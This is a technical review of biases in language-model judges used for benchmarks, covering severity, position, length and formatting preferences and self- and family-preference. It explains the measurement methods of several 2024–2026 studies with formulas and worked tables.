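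One severity figure per model did not capture all the differences between the models. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and item, and 30 of the 90 were statistically significant. The models were especially likely to apply the general label "hate speech", but were generally less likely than expected to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence. In the examples Sachdeva and Boudol examined, the models seemed to read the extreme items literally and apply the general label broadly. If the same happens with political bias, a judge could look too harsh when asked "is this biased?" and too lenient when asked about a specific kind of bias.

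The models' severity also varied with the group a comment targeted. All nine rated comments aimed at Muslims as more hateful than the human-based scale predicted, while most rated comments aimed at gay people as less hateful than it predicted. Because human ratings set the baseline, these gaps do not show whether the people or the models were more accurate. Correcting for a model's average severity would still leave differences from the human ratings that depend on the group targeted.

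When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questionnaire's ten questions, the four least capable of the nine models became significantly more severe. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring options fell by almost half. The models agreed well on the item about violence even though its five response options did not behave like steps in a consistent order, so agreement between models did not guarantee that the scale worked.

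### Replacing a judge with a newer or larger one

Benchmarks eventually have to replace their judges because developers retire old models. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared upgrading to larger models, using Qwen3 models from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, with upgrading through four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. They measured how often each judge matched reference labels on four datasets, three of which involved choosing the better of two answers.

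The Qwen3 judges improved clearly only from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and only on two of the datasets. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. On another dataset, the largest judge scored slightly lower than the smallest, at 76.9% against 77.9%. The MiniMax updates changed accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

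This result is compatible with Sunkavalli's finding that every version change moved the scores, because the two studies measured different things. A judge that becomes stricter takes points off both answers in a pair and can still choose the same winner, so Yang and colleagues' test would miss a change like the 133-point drop in essay scores. A benchmark that reports scores for single answers needs a severity check after each judge update, even if the new judge is just as accurate at choosing between two answers.

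A judge's accuracy on one dataset also does not reliably predict its accuracy on another. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including models released in March 2026. Excluding ties, the judges agreed with people on 79–85% of pairs in MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, whose labels reflect objective correctness, agreement ranged from 65% to 96%. When agreement was corrected for chance, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. None of the datasets in either study measures political bias or tone, so a good result on them is weak evidence that a judge can score those well.

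### The position of an answer

Severity affects all candidates alike, at least in its simplest form. Preferences for the position, length or formatting of an answer can favour particular candidates. Many of the best-known findings about these preferences come from 2023 and 2024, and Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested whether they still held. He ran the experiments between April and June 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, so even this replication does not cover the newest judges. He measured each preference as

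b = P(judge prefers the answer with the feature) − P(judge prefers the other answer).

A score of 0 means no overall preference and 1 means the judge always prefers the feature.

Soumik did not reproduce the older finding that judges favour an answer because of its position. When the judges saw the same answer twice and could declare a tie, the measure of position bias, b, was 0.04 or less for all five. This was an easy test because a tie is the obvious verdict on identical texts. Soumik also had the judges compare 400 real pairs of answers from MT-Bench in both orders, and recorded a tie when the two verdicts disagreed. Ties for Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 12 to 54, so the order still affected a fair number of its choices.

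Part of the confusion arises because a judge can change its verdicts when the answers swap places without favouring either position overall. Suppose the swap changes a judge's verdict on 20 of 100 pairs. If it picks whichever answer comes first in ten of those pairs and whichever comes second in the other ten, it has no overall lean, but its verdicts on all 20 pairs still depend on the order.

Norman and colleagues did find that some judges leaned toward one position overall. They measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. If there were no ties, a gap of 12.5 points would equal a b of 0.25 on Soumik's scale, far above the 0.04 limit he reported for the same model on identical answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B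 also gave almost the same verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated the test, so their consistency did not reveal the lean.

The size and even the direction of position bias change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that the same model leaned towards the second answer when comparing news summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned much more strongly towards the second summary, although its gap in Norman and colleagues' test on MT-Bench was only 4.1 points. A judge therefore needs to be tested for position bias on the benchmark's own items.

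Subjective and long answers seem hard to judge consistently. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which asks judges to compare answers that contain advertising, found that eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts in 31.4% of cases on average when the answers were swapped. The best judge did so in 24.4%. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same position in both orders on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset, which contradicted its first verdict. Better judges are usually more consistent, but the order still affects them. Swapping the answers changed 32.0% of verdicts from the smallest judge that Yang and colleagues tested and 11.7–14.7% of those from the MiniMax models.

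*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that contribute most to measures of inconsistency are often between answers of similar quality, which matter least for working out which candidate is better overall. This is a reason to worry less about inconsistency when the candidates differ widely. It is less reassuring for Anthropic's even-handedness test, where an even-handed candidate loses credit whenever the judge picks a winner because of the order of the answers.

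### Length and formatting

Soumik found no general preference for longer answers among five judge models. He had a model expand short answers to nearly three times their length without adding facts. Llama 3.3 70B (b = 0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.24) preferred the padded versions, as older studies would predict. GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones (−0.12). When the extra length was useful, all five usually preferred it, choosing a full answer over a version cut to about 40% of its length in 88–100% of cases.

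Norman and colleagues found almost no link between answer length and verdicts in any of their 21 judges, with correlations below 0.011. They used ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in many ways besides length, so a bias toward padding could be hard to detect. Soumik's pairs isolate the effect of padding better, but there were only 50, and one model wrote all the padding.

Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's study. The judges compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings, bullet points and bold text. The b for preferring markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. These figures are averages over both orders, so position can't explain them.

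A preference for markdown is only a bias if the formatting does not help readers. Soumik and one volunteer compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73–97% of the same pairs. Two people are too few to settle this, especially as they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose markdown for maths and factual questions but had no preference in creative writing, so markdown may really help readers of technical answers, which would explain some of the judges' preference. Soumik did not test political questions. Until someone does, a bias benchmark that compares different models' answers would be safer if it removed the formatting first.

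Judges that ignore such surface features may still miss the differences a benchmark is meant to measure. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges on edits that should change a verdict and others that should not. At a setting where the judges were stable on 94.5% of the irrelevant edits, they scored only 0.319 for responding to the relevant ones, where 1 is perfect. They were better at noticing when a claim had become broader than when it had become more certain. This could be a serious weakness in judging political bias, since changing "may raise rents" to "will raise rents" can be enough to make an answer take a side.

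## Do judges favour their own answers?

A judge shows self-preference when it scores its own answers higher than their quality warrants. Unlike severity, which affects every candidate the judge scores, self-preference affects only the judge's own answers. It is hard to measure because a judge that ranks its own answers first may be biased or may have written the best ones. Benchmarks usually hide who wrote each answer, so any such bias must come from something in the text.

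### Comparing the judge with a gold judgment

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) compared the scores that judge models gave their own news summaries with the scores they gave other models' summaries. A judge could score its own summaries higher because it is biased towards them or because they are better, so a higher score alone doesn't show self-preference.

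Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, put the problem in a formula. When a judge compares its own answer with a rival's,

P(judge picks its own answer) = σ(d + b),

where d is how much better its own answer really is, b is the bonus it gives itself, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. A judge with better answers and no bias (d = 1, b = 0) picks itself 73% of the time. So does a biased judge whose answers are no better than the rival's (d = 0, b = 1). The win rate alone cannot tell them apart.

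Their solution, the DBG score, subtracts the verdict of an unbiased "gold" judge:

DBG = average of [σ(d + b) − σ(d)].

The first judge now scores 0 and the second scores 23 percentage points. In practice, the gold judgment was the combined verdict of three models that were not being tested: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. On 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, the larger model's win rate was 66% by the gold judgments and 63% by human judgments. The gold and human judgments agreed on only 74 of the pairs, so the gold judgments are better for estimating an overall win rate than for judging a single pair.

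Comparing a judge with gold judgments can reverse a conclusion about whether it favours its own answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1 70B, while the gold judgments gave them 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Comparing Qwen only with the Llama model, which gave Qwen's answers 50.0% on the same pairs, suggests instead that Qwen favours itself.

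Chen, Wang and colleagues also found that small models had much higher DBG scores than large ones. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7%, while Qwen2.5-14B scored only 2.1%. This difference may reflect how well the models judge more than how much they favour their own answers. A judge that picked winners at random would give its own answers a win rate of 50%. If their true win rate were 10%, the judge would have a DBG score of 40% despite having no preference for itself.

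A second weakness of the DBG score is that its formula makes the same bonus count for less when the two answers are far apart in quality. With b = 1, the score is 23 points if the answers are equally good, but only 3 points if the judge's own answer is much better (d = 3). Two judges with equal bias can therefore get different scores because their answers were compared with those of different rivals.

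### Tasks with checkable answers

A gold judgment is unnecessary when a program can check the answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. To separate warranted from unwarranted preference, the study used only pairs with exactly one correct answer. It called a vote for the judge's own correct answer legitimate self-preference and a vote for its own wrong answer harmful self-preference.

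When the strong judges preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. On the maths problems, the largest Qwen2.5 model was right in 96.6% of the cases where it chose its own answer. For the strongest Qwen and Llama models, the figures on the other two tasks were between 81% and 89%. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90.

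Strong models often chose their own answer even when it was wrong. Qwen2.5-72B did so in 86% of such cases on the maths problems and 73% on the multiple-choice questions. The share of legitimate votes can still be high because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 960 of 1,000 pairs, and it votes for itself in 950 of those. Its answer is wrong in the other 40, and it votes for itself in 34. Then 97% of its votes for itself are legitimate, even though it voted for itself in 85% of the cases where it was wrong.

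### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with someone else's

A judge may vote for its own wrong answer without favouring itself, because the mistake that led to the answer can also lead to the vote. Suppose a model answers 12 to a maths problem whose solution is 15. When it later judges 12 against 15, it makes the same mistake and votes for 12, and it would probably have done so whoever had written that answer.

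Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's. They then looked for other models whose answers to the same question were also worse than that rival's, and had the judge repeat the comparison with one of those answers in place of its own. Self-preference is the excess:

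excess = P(votes for its own worse answer) − P(votes for another model's worse answer).

They applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, including the three described above, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared when the judge's own answer was absent. Half of the experiments lost statistical significance, and 44% showed either no self-preference or a bias against the judge's own answers.

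The average hides large differences between judges:

| Judge | Task | Probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | General instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | General instructions | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | General instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice | 35.5% | 0.3 |
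| Qwen2.5-72B | Multiple choice | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

The smallest Qwen model, which had the very high DBG score, chose between answers roughly at random and showed no sign of self-preference. Among the Qwen models on general instructions, the excess was close to zero or negative up to 3 billion parameters and then rose steadily, to 11.9 points at 32 billion. The DBG scores showed the opposite trend, but both results can be correct because they measure different things. A large model writes fewer weak answers, so its overall win rate is close to correct, but it favours the weak answers it does write more strongly.

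When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were retested on the kind of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, they were less likely to vote for their own weaker summaries than for other models' weaker ones. With this comparison as a control, the early evidence of self-preference in these two models no longer held.

More of the effect remained on open-ended tasks, which are closer to judging bias and tone. The control removed 98.8% of the effect on the maths problems, but 82.6% on translation, 79.2% on general instructions and 67.6% on truthfulness. However, other models decided which answers were worse on the open-ended tasks, and their verdicts are less certain than the solutions to the maths problems.

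The control also depends on the replacement answers being as bad as the judge's own. Two answers that lose to the same rival may still differ in quality, since one may lose narrowly and the other by a lot. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they kept only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, which makes a serious mismatch less likely. Some replacements may also come from models in the judge's own family. If the judge favours those models too, the subtraction would remove part of a real bias.

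The control also casts doubt on one proposed remedy, which is to have judges reason step by step before the verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they did this. With the control, the benefit was inconsistent, and reasoning seemed to increase self-preference in the Qwen models.

### Using human scores as the reference

The studies so far mostly ask a judge to choose between two answers. Many benchmarks use scores instead, and for these Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, estimated self-preference with a regression. It predicts the score a judge gives an answer from the score people gave it:

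judge's score = α + δ + β × H + γ × own + λ × family + η + ε.

The letters have different meanings here from those in the Rasch model:

- α is a constant shared by all scores.
- δ is the judge's offset. A lenient judge has a higher one than a severe judge.
- H is the average human score for the answer, and β is the judge's sensitivity to it. If β is close to 1, the judge's scores rise and fall with people's.
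- γ is self-preference. The variable "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 if it did not.
- λ is family preference. The variable "family" is 1 if a different model from the judge's family wrote the answer, and 0 otherwise.
- η is an adjustment for the criterion, since judges may score conciseness, for example, more generously than correctness.
- ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

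Suppose β = 0.8, γ = 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge scores an unrelated model's answer at 0.4 and its own at 0.65. Writing better answers than its rivals does not by itself give a judge a positive γ, because H already accounts for the quality of the answers. Leniency doesn't either, because it is included in δ.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues used 596 prompts that asked for summaries or answers to questions. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered every prompt and then judged the 5,364 answers. Three trained people also rated every answer. Both people and models used six criteria: completeness, conciseness, logical robustness, logical correctness, helpfulness and faithfulness to the source. The team collected the answers and judgments in November 2024, so all nine models are now old.

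GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores predicted. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Claude and GPT judges also gave extra points to other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

A judge's self-preference also depended on the criterion. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers most on logical correctness, and Mistral Large did so on faithfulness. Llama 3 8B's negative result came largely from faithfulness, where it rated its own answers unusually harshly even though people saw little difference between the models. Most judges favoured themselves more on open questions than on summaries. A single self-preference figure for GPT-4o would therefore be misleading, and a figure for correctness may not apply to tone.

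The study found small self-preference effects, of about 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1. They could still matter because average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so a gap between two models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, could be about the same size.

The weakest part of the study is the human scores it depends on. Agreement between the raters averaged 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It was 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness but only about 0.15 for conciseness, logical robustness and faithfulness. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but when most answers get top marks, raters will often agree by chance, and their scores contain little information about which answers are better.

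Inaccurate human scores can make a judge appear to favour its own answers when it doesn't. Suppose a judge's own answers are truly 0.04 better than the others, but the human averages show only half of that difference. An accurate judge would score its answers 0.04 higher, and the regression would count the missing 0.02 as self-preference, an error as large as the effect the study reports. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that noisy human ratings can inflate their estimates.

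Replacing the human scores with scores from models outside the families being tested left the pattern much the same, as did adjusting for answer length. Removing the weakest models shrank the estimates slightly, but those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed significant. The study used a lenient 10% threshold for significance, so with nine judges, about one false alarm would be expected even if none were biased. The results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are stronger because they held up under several checks, but a borderline result for any other judge deserves little weight.

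### Familiar text, recognition and style

If a judge does not know which answer is its own, how could it favour it? One explanation is that judges like text that is familiar to them. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is for a model:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, given the ones before it. If the model gave every word a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If it gave every word one tenth, the perplexity is 10. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity for that model, since it writes by choosing words it considers likely.

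Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and checked how often people and judges chose the first answer in each group. Most of the six judges preferred the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so clearly more than people did. For most of the judges, this pattern was similar whether or not one of the answers was their own. This suggests that they favoured familiar, low-perplexity text in general, including their own answers.

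If that is right, a judge should also favour other models that write like it, so excluding its scores of its own answers would leave much of the problem in place.

However, Wataoka and colleagues could not calculate perplexity for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference in their study, because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities. They also tested newer Llama models, which again favoured low-perplexity text more than people did, but these tests did not include answers written by the Llama models. Clear, conventional writing may tend to have low perplexity, so part of the preference could be a judgment about quality.

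GPT-4's self-preference score may be inflated. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. Wataoka and colleagues take the difference, 0.52, as its self-preference. But people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, and the pairs it lost may include many close calls and careless votes, on which even an unbiased judge would often disagree with people.

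A second explanation is that judges favour their own writing because they recognise it. Panickssery and colleagues found that models which were better at identifying their own summaries also favoured them more. This is a correlation, and a third factor such as distinctive style could make a text both easier to recognise and more attractive to the judge. Roytburg and colleagues give another reason for doubt. They found that, on questions a judge had answered badly, its uncertainty about its own answer was closely correlated (0.85) with its uncertainty about another model's. If judges favoured their own answers because they recognised them, they would presumably have been more certain about those answers.

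Style is the third explanation. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the answers of both models in a pair in the same style. The DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7% to 7.2% with an "attractive" style, and that of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.4% to 5.9% with a humorous one. Training a Llama and a Qwen model on the same conversations also reduced the Llama model's score from 10.5% to 2.1% and the Qwen model's from 2.1% to 1.1%.

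Rewriting an answer changes its style, makes it less familiar to the model that wrote it, and makes it harder for that model to recognise, so the experiment supports all three explanations of self-preference equally well. It does suggest that wording contributes to self-preference and that something else does too, because some self-preference remained after the rewriting.

### True and false authorship labels

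In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues separated authorship from wording by having models select ready-made sentences instead of writing their own. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a list of 200 sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model picked 20 as the most useful and repeated the task until it had made 30 selections. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other criteria.

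The ten models' selections differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. A judge could therefore have favoured its own selections, even though it had written none of the sentences.

Chae and colleagues found almost no self-preference on average after adjusting for the severity of each judge and the general quality of each model's selections. The estimate was 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same marks. Before these adjustments, several judges seemed to favour their own selections. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher than the others, GPT-5.5 0.86 points higher and Claude Opus 4.7 0.51 points higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. But nearly every judge gave Kimi's selections high scores, so Kimi was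 mostly agreeing with the rest.

Individual judges may have favoured or marked down their own answers, because these effects can cancel out in the average. When the researchers kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them, it was still not significant on average, but it differed widely from judge to judge, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points.

In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. They formed 40 pairs for each judge, using some selections more than once. Each pair contained one of the judge's own selections and one from another model that the judge had scored about equally when it did not know the source. The judge then scored both selections twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled "another language model". Selections averaged about 4.9 points with the first label and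 4.5 with the second. The true source had no detectable effect on the scores.

All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to selections labelled as another model's. Compared with their scores without any label, six judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the other label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores under the other label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but by less under the "own" label.

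A follow-up with 90 research proposals written by models found a smaller effect. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

Chae and colleagues see their results as evidence against the familiarity explanation. The label results are convincing evidence, because an identical selection is equally familiar under both labels. The first experiment is less convincing, because the familiarity explanation is mainly about wording and every selection drew on the same 200 sentences.

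In benchmarks, authorship labels matter only if the judge learns which model wrote the answer. Most benchmarks leave out the candidate's name, but a candidate that mentions its name or developer may in effect be labelling its own transcript. Removing these details before judging would be an easy precaution, though the study did not test whether it works.

### Self-preference under rubrics

A detailed rubric should leave a judge less room for favouritism. Instead of asking which answer is better, it asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer contains a comma. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether this prevents self-preference. They looked at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as passed. Their measure is

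ratio = judge's rate of wrong passes for its own answers ÷ its average rate for unrelated models' answers.

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Models from the judge's own family do not count as unrelated, so family preference cannot affect the result.

Twelve models judged one another on two benchmarks where a program could check every criterion. One, IFEval, has instructions such as "no commas". Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two results were statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with an interval from 0.48 to 2.53, which is too wide to support any conclusion.

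The second benchmark, LiveCodeBench, asks for computer programs, and the judges had to predict whether each program would pass a series of tests. Most judges clearly favoured themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.78, and GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, although 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. A very accurate judge can have a large ratio because it makes few mistakes about other models. For example, a judge that wrongly passed 10% of its own failing programs and 0.5% of other models' failing programs would have a ratio of 20.

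GPT-5's result may also reflect the difficulty of the tests. A strong model tends to fail only the hardest ones, and if it misunderstood a problem when writing the program, it will probably misunderstand it again when judging. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remained when they controlled for difficulty and judge quality. The formula for the ratio of 20 doesn't include these controls, so the ratio probably overstates favouritism.

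Among the open-weight models, judges favoured their own answers much more when comparing them with another model's than when applying a rubric to one answer at a time. But asking for a single overall score, without a rubric, reduced self-preference about as much. Judges also favoured their own answers slightly more when they were given one criterion at a time than when they were given the whole list.

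HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people, comes closest to testing tone. Some criteria are factual, and others concern how the answer communicates with the user. Since a program cannot check these criteria, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges from different families as the reference. GPT-5 favoured its own answers, with a ratio of 1.54, where 1 is neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was close to neutral at 0.93, and Llama 4 Maverick was harder on itself than on others at 0.71. GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher overall than a panel of judges did. Across all judges, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, which can be enough to change the order of leading models.

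Self-preference on HealthBench was stronger for criteria about communication than for criteria about accuracy. It was also stronger for negative criteria, which deduct points for a specific fault, so a judge that favours itself on these overlooks faults in its own answers. Rubrics for bias consist largely of negative criteria. OpenAI's five axes of political bias all describe faults, and OpenAI uses a version of GPT-5 as the judge, so the scores for GPT-5's answers need to be checked with a judge from another developer.

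## Do judges favour models from their own family?

A benchmark can avoid self-preference by never letting a model score its own answers, but its judge may still favour other models from the same developer.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that Claude and GPT judges favoured models from their own family, but did not find this in Llama or Mistral judges. They used human scores from raters who often disagreed. Another approach is to compare the scores that several judges give the same answers.

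### Four families judging one another

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, took this approach with four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied models of two sizes, and no judge scored its own text. The candidates answered 194 prompts from MT-Bench and two similar collections. Every judge then compared every pair of candidates in both orders:

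194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgments.

A candidate gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders of the answers, so both candidates get 0.5 if the judge picks a different winner when the order is swapped. The average of these scores is the judge's support for that candidate's family. The two candidates' scores in each comparison add up to 1, so a judge's support for the four families always averages 0.5.

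### Rows and columns

Suppose the results are in a table with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate family. The obvious test looks along a row and asks whether the Qwen judge supports Qwen more than it supports the other families. But Qwen may simply have written better answers. Awuni and colleagues show the problem by splitting the support that judge j gives to candidate c into parts:

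P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + γ(j, c).

Here b(c) is how much better or worse than average the candidate is, and γ(j, c) is the interaction, the part that belongs to this particular pair of judge and candidate. Severity needs no term because every judge hands out the same total. For a family f, the row comparison gives

support for f − average support for the other three families = 4/3 × [b(f) + γ(f, f)].

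The factor of 4/3 appears because the values of b add up to zero. If family f is b(f) above the mean, the other three are on average b(f)/3 below it, so the gap is 4/3 × b(f). The interactions along a row also add up to zero, so the same factor applies to them. The result therefore mixes the judge's preference with the candidate's quality.

The column comparison keeps the candidate fixed and changes the judge:

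own judge's support for f − average support for f from the other three judges = 4/3 × γ(f, f).

The candidate's quality is the same in every term, so it cancels. The two comparisons give very different results:

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Column comparison (points) | Row comparison (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16 |
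| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | 0 |

In the row comparison, the Qwen judge looks strongly biased and the Yi judge looks neutral, but in the column comparison both raise their own family by 7.6 percentage points. Awuni and colleagues estimated each family's ability from wins and losses, using a Bradley–Terry model. The row results had a correlation of 0.95 with ability, so they mostly measured which family wrote the best answers. The column results had a correlation of −0.24. Four families are very few for a correlation, but the formula explains why the row correlation is so high.

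The average lift across the four families was 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. The lift was statistically significant for each family.

### When judges score answers one at a time

The column comparison works for Awuni and colleagues because their judges all hand out the same total. Judges that score single answers do not, and their severity distorts the result. In the invented panel, judge A scored the three candidates 66, 62 and 60, judge B scored them 70, 78 and 70, and judge C scored them 80, 82 and 86. Every judge's true family bonus is 6 points, but neither comparison recovers it reliably:

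| Judge and candidate | Row comparison | Column comparison | Both averages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and a | 66 − 61 = 5 | 66 − 75 = −9 | 6 |
| B and b | 78 − 70 = 8 | 78 − 72 = 6 | 6 |
| C and c | 86 − 81 = 5 | 86 − 65 = 21 | 6 |

Judge B's row result is too high because candidate b is actually the best. Judge A's column result is negative because judge A is strict with every candidate, and judge C's column result is far too high because judge C is lenient.

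The last column of the table comes from double-centring, which removes both the judge's average and the candidate's average:

residual = score − judge's average − candidate's average + overall average.

For judge A and candidate a, the residual is 66 − 62.7 − 72 + 72.7 = 4. It is also 4 for the other two same-family pairs, and −2 for every unrelated pair. The difference between 4 and −2 is the 6-point bonus. The same-family residual is smaller than the bonus because the bonus also raised the averages that the formula subtracts.

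A real panel of three judges shows the same distortion. In *Re-Search* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), six models tried to work out the main idea of a research paper by asking yes-or-no questions, and three judges rated their guesses from 1 to 10. The Gemma judge rated its own family's candidate 1.51 points higher than the other two judges did, while the Qwen judge rated its own family's candidate 0.71 points lower. But the Gemma judge was also 1.21 points more generous to the other candidates, and the Qwen judge 0.88 points stricter. After subtracting each judge's general leniency or strictness, the Gemma judge favoured its own family's candidate by 0.30 points, the Qwen judge by 0.17 and the third judge, GPT-OSS, by 0.33. The judges were themselves among the candidates, so this is strictly speaking self-preference, but a judge's severity hides family preference in the same way.

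### How far the lifts can be trusted

All the judges in *Who Judges Matters* saw the same answers, so good answers alone cannot make a judge score its own family higher than the other judges do. A judge could still do this without favouritism if it were better than the others at noticing real strengths in its own family's answers.

To test whether the judges were merely recognising better answers, Awuni and colleagues had three researchers compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. They excluded one researcher for poor-quality work, using criteria set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, and 248 of those had usable verdicts from all four judges. On these pairs, judges had about 45% higher odds of supporting an answer from their own family (a regression coefficient of 0.370). If they had merely been recognising better answers, the coefficient should have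 fallen when the human verdicts were added to the regression, but it rose slightly to 0.382. However, the two researchers agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs, so their verdicts are a noisy measure of quality, and adjusting for them can remove only part of the influence of quality.

As with the DBG score, random judging can look like favouritism, because random choices would support every family at 50%. The Yi judge supported Yi at 49.7%, against 42.1% from the other judges, so random choices could have produced almost all of Yi's lift. They could not have produced Gemma's, because they only move support towards 50%, and Gemma's support was below 50% from the other judges and above 50% from its own.

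Llama's lift of 3.4 points is doubtful for a different reason. When the Qwen judge favours Qwen, it takes support away from the other families, including Llama. This lowers Llama's average in the column comparison, which makes the Llama judge look more generous to Llama. By the study's figures, the preferences of the other three judges could account for about 2 of the 3.4 points. A small or absent family preference in Llama would fit Spiliopoulou and colleagues' findings. Pombal and colleagues likewise saw no strong family preference among Llama models on HealthBench, the set of medical conversations.

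The evidence for the average lift is stronger. The lift was positive in all 72 versions of the analysis that Awuni and colleagues tried, but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. A second run, with smaller judges loaded at higher numerical precision, gave a lift of 6.6 points. Dropping the Qwen judge reduced the lift to 3.7 points, a larger reduction than from dropping any other judge.

### The role of familiar text

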